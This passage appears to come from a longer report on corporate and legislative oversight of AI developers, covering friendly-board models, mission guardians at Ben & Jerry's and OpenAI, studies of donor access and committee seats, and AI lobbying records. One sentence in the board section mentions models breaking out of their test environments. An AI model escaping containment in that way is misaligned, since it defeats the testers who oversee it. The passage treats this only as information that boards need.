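A board can also be weak because the owners want it to be. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they depend on the chief executive for information in both roles. The chief executive likes the better advice that comes from sharing information, but dislikes that it also makes directors better at overruling the chief executive's choices. The chief executive therefore shares less with directors who monitor too closely.

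To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the chief executive loses 40 points if overruled and gains 10 points from a well-informed board's advice if still in control. Advice from an uninformed board is worth nothing.

| Board | Chance of overruling if told nothing | Chance of overruling if told everything | Chief executive's score for silence | Chief executive's score for telling |
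|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 20% | −4 | 0 |
| Strict | 20% | 60% | −8 | −20 |

Suppose a chief executive tells a friendly board everything and a strict board nothing. Both boards overrule the chief executive 20% of the time, but the strict board does so without the chief executive's information. Shareholders who understood this might choose friendly directors, and the resulting board would be friendly without being captured. An outsider who sees only a docile board cannot tell whether shareholders wanted it that way or the chief executive captured it without knowing how its directors were chosen.

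Safety information inside a lab fits this model well. Staff who answer to the chief executive are the first to know the results of dangerous-capability tests, how many times a model broke out of its test environment, and what doubts the testers have. A director who has promised to stop any unsafe release gives the chief executive a reason to pass on a reassuring summary. A friendly board may not help much either, because few directors know enough to give useful advice on testing a frontier model. If advice is worth 2 points instead of 10, the chief executive scores −6.4 for telling the friendly board and −4 for silence, and so tells neither board.

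Companies can escape the trade-off by separating the directors who advise from those who monitor, and giving the monitors another source of information. In a 2005 version of the paper, Adams and Ferreira discuss splitting the two roles, as several European countries do with management and supervisory boards. An audit committee does something similar inside a single board. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers without also informing the monitors. The monitors still need information, which Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek from managers below the chief executive. The board would have to protect those managers from reprisals. For an AI developer, that suggests a head of safety testing who reports to a board committee and cannot be dismissed without its consent. A rule that test logs go to the committee automatically would help more, since it would not depend on anyone's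 willingness to speak up.

### Guardians with nothing to gain

The models so far assume that directors serve shareholders. The mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to put shareholders first, and they choose their own successors. The usual criticism is that they will do too little. Profit is easy to measure and reward, but nobody can write a bonus for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no material reason to work hard at it. They do have reasons to give way:

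- Investors supply money in stages and can ask for changes before the next one.
- Partners, such as the large technology companies that sell computing power, can use their position in the same way.
- A founder whom the company cannot easily replace can threaten to leave.
- Employees whose pay is largely in shares lose money whenever the guardians hold back a product.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept this criticism but add that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much, both hurting investors and defeating their own mission. They call this "double trouble" and find it at two of the three companies that, by their count, have ever paired profit-seeking investors with guardians of this kind. The two are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Fried discloses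 that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board on which it filled only two of the 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected one another, and only they could remove a member of their group.

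Under the agreement, Unilever appointed the company's chief executive and ran its finance and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For about 20 years, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever's chosen chief executive from closing a Vermont factory. The two sides later fell out over ice cream sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the directors about sales in the territories, and in July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management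 to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew Zinger's license. The Unilever-appointed chief executive, who controlled the website, had added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors told NBC that this was not their position.

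At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including a New York fund that held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, and its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022. Fried and Reiter count all of this as part of the damage, but some of it has other explanations. Unilever reported disappointing results in the same weeks that its shares fell, and a press report they cite attributed the fall to commodity prices. The article they cite on the chief executive's exit mentions a failed deal and the arrival of an activist investor.

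In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had turned a licensee whose contract was about to expire into an owner. The directors sued, and Unilever settled in December 2022, promising among other things two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would select with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed over which groups qualified, and the directors sued again in 2024. Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism (Fortune, 2026).

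Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which limited directors to nine years of service, disqualifying Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

### The case for insulated guardians

The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read as a reason to give guardians more power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the two-tier structure left the company's mission exposed to a parent company that nobody could check. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website, the money and, as it turned out, the Israeli business. On this reading, the guardians failed because they had a formal veto but depended on Unilever for almost everything they needed to enforce it. Their defeat would then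 be weak evidence about what guardians with real control could achieve.

The record is also better than the last five years suggest. The arrangement with Unilever ran for two decades without an open fight, and because the two sides settled matters in private, outsiders can't count how often Unilever gave way. If guardians work, much of their effect will be in plans that managers never propose, while their failures will be widely reported. Two breakdowns are also a small sample, as Fried and Reiter recognize.

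Defenders can also argue that a guardian's job sometimes requires investors to lose money. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians who cost investors money while advancing their mission would be working as intended, but say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. A mistaken veto on a flavor or a license loses some sales, while failing to veto a dangerous model might do far more harm, so a reasonable person could accept several needless fights at an AI company to prevent one disaster.

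Fried and Reiter prefer a safeguard that Anthropic has, which lets a large enough majority of investors remove the company's guardians. This makes a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely, but Fried and Reiter concede that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They expect investors not to use this power when humanity is truly at risk. That is plausible if the danger is plain to everyone, but guardians matter most when they have seen something in the test results that investors have not seen or do not want to believe.

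Guardians who are insulated from investors can still face pressure from others, including employees. No investor could remove the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, but they gave way after about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Guardians at one company also cannot stop other companies. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to take up whatever profitable work a company with guardians gives up, in which case even a wise veto may achieve little.

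### Three overseers and a six-week delay

An example with invented numbers makes the different motives easier to compare. A developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model. There is a 2% chance that the model has a fault that would cause a serious accident, and a six-week delay would be enough to find and fix it. The delay would cost the company 1% of its value, or $5 billion. An accident would cost the company $100 billion and people outside it $200 billion.

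The delay is worth it for everyone taken together (2% of $300 billion is $6 billion) but not for the owners alone (2% of $100 billion is $2 billion).

For example, three people could press for the delay. One is a director who owns $10 million of shares. The second is a director who owns none, earns $300,000 a year in fees and expects to serve four more years, so the seat is worth $1.2 million. Voting for the delay, which the chief executive opposes, would raise this director's chance of losing the seat by 10 percentage points, and an accident would raise it by 50. The third is a trustee who helps choose directors, owns no shares and has small, fixed pay.

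| | Director with $10 million in shares | Director with fees only | Trustee with no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected personal cost of the delay | $100,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Expected personal gain from avoiding an accident | $40,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Chance of a fault above which the delay pays personally | 5% | 20% | None |

Society as a whole gains from the delay if the chance of a fault is above about 1.7%. Between 1.7% and 5%, the director with shares has a financial reason to vote against a delay that would benefit society. The director living on fees has a financial reason to do so up to 20%, despite having no shares and counting as independent under most definitions.

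Asking for test logs is different from voting for a delay. Suppose the logs would reveal any fault, so a director who asks for them needs to press for a delay only in the 2% of cases where something is wrong. The director with shares now gains $38,000 on average by asking. That director monitors well when the logs give clear answers, but poorly when they are ambiguous and the choice is whether to wait anyway.

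Suppose that being a nuisance adds one percentage point to the chance that the director on fees loses the seat, an expected cost of $12,000. That cancels the gain from avoiding an accident, and counting the small risk of having to press for a delay, the director is $2,400 worse off for having asked. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Warther with a similar result, in which a director who reports bad news risks the seat if the rest of the board disagrees. Directors who share a worry may each wait for someone else to raise it.

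The trustee has no financial reason to go easy on the company or to read the logs, so only conscience and reputation motivate the trustee to monitor. These may work well, but a trustee who never asks anything may face no consequences for years, until something goes wrong. This is the simplest form of the criticism that trustees do too little. Having no financial stake would also let a trustee demand a delay when the chance of a fault is one in a million, which is the criticism that trustees do too much.

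If the law made the company compensate outsiders in full, an accident would cost it $300 billion, and the director with shares would favor a delay above 1.7%, the same threshold as society's. This would have much less effect on the director paid in fees, who worries about losing the seat.

### Independent of whom

The usual test of a director's independence looks at ties to management. A partner in a venture capital firm that owns a tenth of the company can pass it and still lose a lot of money from a delay. A retired executive who has sold every share but remains close to the chief executive can fail it despite having no financial stake in the delay. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of earlier studies, found that board composition was unrelated to company performance but was associated with different decisions on matters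 such as replacing the chief executive. Independence from management may therefore change a board's decisions without making the company better run or safer.

A director who is independent of both management and investors may still not be loyal to the public. Removing those ties removes reasons to go easy on the company, but it doesn't motivate directors to work hard or teach them what the public needs. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did not owe their seats to Unilever or its chief executive. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors nonetheless took the company into a cause outside its historical mission. They also note that Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, ran a separate nonprofit that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation supported while she was a trustee of the foundation. A test of ties to management or investors would have missed that connection.

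Loyalty to the public would require someone who could hold directors to it. Delaware's public benefit corporation law, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses, states that the public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to the intended beneficiaries.

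## Experiments and natural experiments on legislators and directors

Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. A senator who takes an AI company's money and then meets often with its lobbyists might well have met with them anyway. Similarly, a struggling company may add outside directors because it is struggling, so anyone who compared companies at that point might think the directors had caused the trouble.

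The best way to separate cause from coincidence is random assignment. In a field experiment, researchers assign treatments at random in a real setting, for example by choosing at random which offices receive which letter. Where they can't, they look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as a new law affects one group but not a similar one. They then check whether the affected group changed more than the other, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

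Nobody seems to have published an experiment or natural experiment on the oversight of AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of a chemicals bill, state insurance committees, federal spending and ordinary listed companies, and some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

### Meetings for donors

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, in the summer of 2013. The group asked 191 members of the House for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, around a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend, but the group told only some of the offices about the donations.

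The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, and picked one from each set at random. That office got an email about a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two got the same email with "local constituents" in place of that phrase. CREDO's staff followed a script in all later messages, and two people who did not know which email an office had received ranked the officials who came.

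| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) | Probability of so large a gap if the label made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

(One sentence in the article gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that scheduled a meeting. Its results table makes clear that those are the shares that did not.)

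Donors got only slightly more meetings, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they met with more senior people. Eight offices sent a chief of staff or a member of Congress to meet donors, compared with three for the comparison group. Because these numbers are small, the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

The emails didn't say whom the donors had given to, so the offices were not knowingly repaying a gift, though some staff may have assumed they were. Staff may also have hoped for later donations, or thought donors were better informed or more committed. The experiment can't show which of these motives applied. It also can't show how donors compare with people from outside the district, since everyone in it was a constituent.

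The experiment also does not show an effect on policy. Nine more members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and the House never voted on it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the experiment is good evidence that a record of giving gets attention, but it leaves open whether that attention changes anything.

Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for wealthy donors and corporate executives. That may be right for most executives, but the head of a frontier developer can see the Speaker of the House without mentioning a donation, so being identified as a donor might add very little. The result probably applies better to those with less access, such as small AI companies, academics and campaigners. A safety group with donors among its members would be more likely than one without to meet a chief of staff instead of a junior aide.

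### Money that follows a seat

Kalla and Broockman changed what offices knew about contributions, while other research examines how contributions change when a legislator gains or loses power. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, assembled committee lists for all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 and matched them to campaign contributions. They linked ten industries to the committees that oversee them, such as banks to banking committees and hospitals to health committees.

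Legislators on a committee that oversaw an industry received nearly four times as much in contributions from that industry as other legislators did. The committee seat did not cause most of that gap, because future members were already raising more from the industry before they joined. Fouirnaies and Hall followed the same people over time, compared them with colleagues who did not switch committees, and found that joining raised contributions from the industry by roughly 25%. Industries that the committee did not oversee gave little or nothing extra.

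The effect varied a lot by industry. Insurers gave about two and a half times as much to a legislator who joined the insurance committee. Farm interests and banks gave about 60% more to new members of the committees overseeing their industries. Defense and education groups showed no clear response. The difference between insurance and defense makes sense if donors care about policy, because state legislatures decide a great deal about insurance and very little about defense.

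Fouirnaies and Hall also studied the leaders who assign committee seats. States differ in which leader has this power, and some have moved it from one post to another, so the researchers could partly separate its effect from that of a leader's other powers. Gaining the power raised a leader's contributions from interest groups by about 50%. In the narrowest test, on 17 cases in which a leader kept the same post but gained or lost the power, the estimated effect was also positive but too uncertain to rule out chance. Joining a rules committee also raised contributions, but joining the main budget committees had little effect.

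These estimates come from a 2016 draft. The later article, *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, uses a larger dataset of more than 440,000 observations and reports that roughly 95% of listed US companies have never given to a campaign. Another study of state legislatures, *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, covers more than 45,000 legislator sessions and also finds that industries direct money to the committee and party leaders who regulate them.

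All of this evidence concerns what donors think they are buying. They might be wrong, or they might be paying to avoid being ignored. In a summary of their article, Fouirnaies and Hall acknowledge that direct effects of the money on policy are very difficult to establish.

If AI developers behave like insurers, their money should go wherever legislators are actually writing the rules. Federal preemption of state AI laws would then move some of it from state capitols to Washington. Contribution records would show only part of this shift, because super PACs may not give to candidates and their spending would not appear in data like these. A company that preferred super PACs could therefore look as if it had lost interest in legislative committees.

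### What a seat is worth

In the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee obtained twice as much in earmarks (money set aside for particular local projects) as other senators, according to LegBranch's *The power of committee chairs*. Political scientists long assumed that a good committee seat brings federal money home, but the seat probably does not explain this gap, because senators about to join the committee were already doing well.

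Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, used decades of records on federal spending and on committee and subcommittee seats to compare the same members of Congress at different times. An ordinary seat brought a district little or no extra money, but a chair brought more. Berry (2016), in *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought*, advised journalists, interest groups and scholars to pay less attention to the members of supposedly important committees and more to the people who chair them and their subcommittees.

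Arkansas state legislators choose committee seats in an order decided by lot, so those who get their favorite seats differ from the rest mainly in luck. *Do Better Committee Assignments Meaningfully Benefit Legislators?* (2015) used this lottery to test whether getting those seats helped legislators later, and found that it helped little, if at all.

Other researchers disagree. Alvarez and Saving (1995), in *Congressional committees and the political economy of federal outlays*, reported strong and systematic evidence that committee members steer money to their districts. More recently, Leah Rosenstiel found that committee members still change policy to benefit their states, as the Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* describes. Both findings can be true alongside Berry and Fowler's, because a member could insert a formula that favors the home state in one program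 without noticeably raising the district's total funding.

For AI, the most useful finding is probably the gap between committee chairs and other members. A developer may gain little by winning over an ordinary member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the chair's support could decide which bills the committee considers. Berry and Fowler's results also weaken the theory that members use committees to serve their districts, which gives less reason to expect members from areas full of data centers to do much for the data centers there from an ordinary seat.

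Federal spending is an imperfect guide to regulation, however. If an ordinary seat is worth so little, it is odd that insurers pay new committee members so much more. Perhaps insurers overrate the seat, or perhaps members can do small but valuable favors that don't show up in spending totals, such as softening a definition in a bill. A favor to an AI developer would probably be of that kind, since a developer mostly wants a safety committee to change wording.

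### Who gets to testify

A committee can also tilt its oversight through its choice of witnesses. Ban and colleagues sorted 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types by employer. Government officials made up 25% of the witnesses. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together made up about 17%, and think tanks and universities about 8%. Congress now hears roughly a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the peak in the late 1970s.

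To see whether the type of witness matters, Ban and colleagues counted how often House witnesses used words connected with evidence and analysis, such as "estimate", "percent" and "risk". Officials and researchers used them most, and private citizens and religious groups least. The count agrees reasonably well with human readers' judgments, with a correlation of 0.6 on a sample of 100 paragraphs, but it is crude, and one of the highest-scoring short remarks was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". A developer's scientist could also score highly while giving a one-sided account.

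Committees call a different mix of witnesses when they are considering a specific bill. In those hearings, the share of witnesses who were agency officials was 7.6 percentage points lower than in other hearings, and the shares of researchers and corporations were each one to two points lower. The share from trade associations was 1.9 points higher and the share from membership groups 3.1 points higher. Ban and colleagues think that committees want expertise while they are exploring a subject and want to know who will object once they have a bill. If hearings on AI follow this pattern, AI companies will have their best chance to testify in their own name before there is a bill, and their trade associations will have a better chance afterwards.

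The table puts numbers on the shift in witnesses under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House.

| Type of witness | Average share of witnesses | Change under divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Agency officials | 34.8% | −2.6 points |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | +2.2 points |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +1.0 point |
| Corporations | 8.1% | No clear change |

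(These averages are for House hearings on legislation, so they differ from the shares for all hearings.)

The share of officials falls by about 2.9 points on the subjects the president talks about most in State of the Union speeches, and by 1.3 points on the rest. This suggests that the drop is partly due to chairs keeping the president's officials from testifying, which gives AI companies no obvious advantage.

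The change is also small. A typical hearing has about ten witnesses, so divided government adds roughly one researcher for every five hearings. The evidence is thinner than the 755,540 witnesses might suggest, because Ban and colleagues compare years within each presidency. Only Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama had both a House controlled by their own party and one controlled by the other party in this period, and all three had their own party's House first. Anything else that happens as a presidency ages, such as officials leaving or chairs losing patience, would therefore look the same in the data as an effect of divided government. President Trump will fit the same sequence when Democrats take over in January 2027, so the next Congress will add a case without separating the two explanations.

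### When Congress closed its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Besides writing reports, the office's staff helped committees find the right scientists and make sense of experts who disagreed. The new Republican majority in the House cut committee staff at the same time as it closed the office.

After losing the office, committees might have invited more outside scientists to replace its advice, or fewer, because nobody was left who knew whom to ask. Ban and colleagues tested this by comparing two heavy users of the office, the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, with the other House committees. Those two had requested 55 reports from the office between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one.

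Before 1995, the share of researchers among witnesses moved in much the same way in both groups. Afterwards the two heavy users fell behind.

| Congress | Change in the researchers' share, relative to other committees | As a proportion of the earlier average (7.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | −4.6 points | 63% lower |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 points | 24% lower |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 points | 51% lower |

Ban and colleagues summarize this as a drop of at least 24%, the smallest of the three estimates. The two committees also heard about two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–96, but after that the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

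Their preferred explanation is that the losses of advisers and committee staff compounded each other. This is plausible, but the study has only two affected committees, and with so few, the usual statistical tests tend to overstate how certain the results are. The same election also gave every committee a new chair, and the figures would look the same if the new chairs of Energy and Commerce and of Science were less interested in academics than the other new chairs were.

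Both committees are now responsible for AI, and Congress still has no in-house body like the one it closed. If Ban and colleagues are right, the committees that most need technical advice on AI are also less able to find independent people to give it. A developer could benefit from that without having caused it. This would be a lack of expertise rather than capture, unless the industry had worked to keep Congress short of experts.

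Adding a few independent scientists to a witness list is hard for a committee whose staff don't know the field. A permanent technical office might give committees more outside experts as well as more inside ones, though the evidence comes from the removal of such an office, and creating one may not have the opposite effect.

### Companies that had to add outsiders

Changes to US governance requirements created a natural experiment on company boards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the US stock exchanges tightened their rules. Listed companies now needed entirely independent audit committees, and most also needed a majority of independent directors on the full board. Many companies already met the new standard, but the others had to recruit outsiders.

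Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used this difference to study how outside directors affect a company's performance. Companies did better after adding outside directors if outsiders could easily learn about the business, and worse if that was hard. The paper judged the difficulty from stock analysts' work, including how many analysts followed the company and how closely their earnings forecasts matched the results.

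Averaging over all companies would hide both effects, which may partly explain why Hermalin and Weisbach's survey found no general link between board composition and company performance. In the second group, an outsider may do harm by taking the seat of an insider who knew the business and then overruling managers with little information. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, managers tell a strict board less, which would leave the outsider knowing even less.

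With two caveats, this suggests that adding independent directors may not make AI companies much safer, because safety information is hard for outsiders to get.

The study measures results for shareholders, so directors who made a developer slower and less profitable by insisting on better tests would count as failures in these data, even if the public gained a lot. A loss in performance is therefore weak evidence that outside directors would protect the public poorly.

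The study's measure of information cost also concerns financial information. Meta would probably count as easy for outsiders to understand because many analysts follow it, but an analyst can forecast its advertising revenue accurately without knowing how its latest model behaved in an internal test. Its board could therefore be well placed to oversee the company's finances but not its AI. If the finding carries over at all, it suggests making safety information easier for directors to get, for instance by giving them their own technical staff, before adding more directors who have to rely on management's summary.

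### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if the director was appointed after the current chief executive took office, because such directors may feel they owe the chief executive their seat. Boards with a larger share of co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and their companies invested more.

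The share of directors who were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took office predicted careful monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors. Formally independent directors who joined later behaved much as if they were not independent.

Companies do not choose directors at random, so cause is harder to establish here than with a rule that forced companies to change. A chief executive who has outlasted most of the board has often done well, and the bargaining in Hermalin and Weisbach's model could then produce some of the same pattern without directors feeling indebted to the chief executive.

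The measure also fails at AI companies whose founders still run them. Mark Zuckerberg has led Meta from the start, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so all directors at both companies count as co-opted. Yet Zuckerberg picks Meta's directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's. For frontier developers, it makes more sense to ask who could have refused to appoint a director than when the director joined.

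### What a study of AI oversight would need

One obstacle to studying AI companies through experiments or natural experiments is that there are too few of them for any statistical method to show much. If six frontier developers agreed to a lottery that gave three of them a safety committee with its own technical staff, there would be 20 possible sets of winners. Even if all three winners then did better than all three losers, that result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the committees made no difference. With four companies, two of them given committees, it would occur one time in six.

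Legislators are better subjects for experiments because there are hundreds of them. Researchers could repeat Kalla and Broockman's experiment with a request to discuss an AI bill, varying whether the visitors came from a developer, a university or a safety group. They could also use Arkansas's lottery for committee seats to test whether legislators assigned to a committee that handles AI bills later vote differently on those bills or start to receive money from technology companies. The change of committee chairs in Congress in January 2027 would be less useful as a natural experiment. Every committee changes party at the same time, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a new chair from that of a new majority.

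There are too few AI developers for an experiment that compares their boards, but randomizing within one company may get around this. A developer makes many decisions a year about releasing models and expanding access to them. It could send directors the raw test logs along with management's summary for a random half of these decisions, then record how often they asked for a delay or another test in each half. That would measure fairly directly whether directors monitor management better when information is easier to get. The company would have to agree to the experiment and to publish the results even if they were unfavorable.

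## Lobbying, donations and stockholdings in the public record

There are no experiments on the oversight of AI, so people who suspect capture in Congress mostly work from public records. US law requires lobbyists to report their clients, campaigns to report their donors, and members of Congress to report their investments. These records make it easy to find ties between legislators and AI companies, but they have large gaps and don't show why a legislator took a position.

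| Record | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports, filed every quarter | Client, subjects, total spent or earned | The side taken, the amount spent on each subject, paid advice that falls short of lobbying |
| Campaign finance reports | Anyone who gives a campaign more than $200 in total | Smaller donors, and donors to nonprofits that campaign on political issues |
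| Members' financial statements and trade reports | Trades above $1,000, up to 45 days later | The exact amount and who decided to trade |
| Reports of privately funded staff travel | Sponsor, destination, schedule | What the hosts asked for |

### Counting lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Because one lobbyist often has several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest.

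The count includes every lobbyist whose filings mentioned AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles at least once in the year. A lobbyist who spent the year on taxes and added AI to a list of subjects counts as much as one who worked only on AI. By this measure, Walmart had as many AI lobbyists as Nvidia (28), and Netflix had 30. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found that Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues were already listing AI. The method also misses some lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been working on data centers.

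Totals of AI lobbying income, like counts of AI lobbyists, include work on other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025, with $37.2 million of it in the last quarter. Firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so if a client pays $60,000 for help with taxes, tariffs and AI, the whole $60,000 goes into the total. The search terms also included "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses".

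But the $130 million leaves out companies' own lobbying departments and consulting that doesn't legally count as lobbying. The defense company TurbineOne, for example, takes advice on AI from a large lobbying firm that is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees. The growth in these totals is probably more reliable than their level, although clients also mention AI more readily now that it is widely discussed.

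Filings by the developers themselves are a better guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic work mostly on AI. The table covers the latest quarter, July to September 2026. Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Apple's from UA.News (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and the other three from Infobae (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*.

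| Company | Spent on federal lobbying | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | $5.1 million in the same quarter of 2023 |
| Apple | $3.1 million | $1.8 million in the same quarter of 2023 |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Its first quarter above $2 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | At least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | First passed $1 million in a quarter in 2026 |

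Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying by June than in all of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 23% from the second quarter to the third, when it was 61% higher than a year earlier.

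The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's total for them is about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain the gap. POGO may have added what the companies paid outside firms, which could count some money twice.

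Even an exact total wouldn't show which positions the companies lobbied for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing lists a subject but not whether the company supported or opposed each part of a bill. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter, so adding their spending together combines money from opposing sides. POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

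Tanglis and O'Grady claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. The increase could just as well be a response to the threat of regulation. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the third quarter of 2026, and lawmakers had introduced at least 99 AI bills in this Congress. Congress passed no broad AI regulation between 2020 and 2022 either, when AI lobbying was flat, though fewer people were asking for regulation then.

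If lobbying works mainly by giving friendly offices free help, as Hall and Deardorff argue, the number of lobbyists a company has may matter more than how much it spends. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, including 88 at Alphabet and 86 at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). An undecided member who wants to understand a bill can easily get a company's reading of it.

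### Direct contributions

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress. Their employees can give up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both a primary and a general election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026). OpenAI's had made 162, worth more than $300,000. These are small sums next to what super PACs spend, but candidates can use them as they like. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees gave to some of the same candidates.)

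Anthropic employees gave the most money to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety ($186,000), and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53 (more than $110,000). Given the limit of $7,000 per donor, at least 27 people must have given to Bores. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens. The filings can't show whether the donations were purely private, and they contain errors. One person was listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations after leaving for Anthropic.

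Bores and Wiener had made their names on AI safety before this money arrived, so it can't explain the bills they wrote. It could still change policy by helping to put them in Congress, since a company can benefit when its staff help to elect legislators who already agree with it. Both want stricter rules, which reassures safety campaigners more than it would people who share Dickinson's suspicion that large firms use regulation against smaller rivals.

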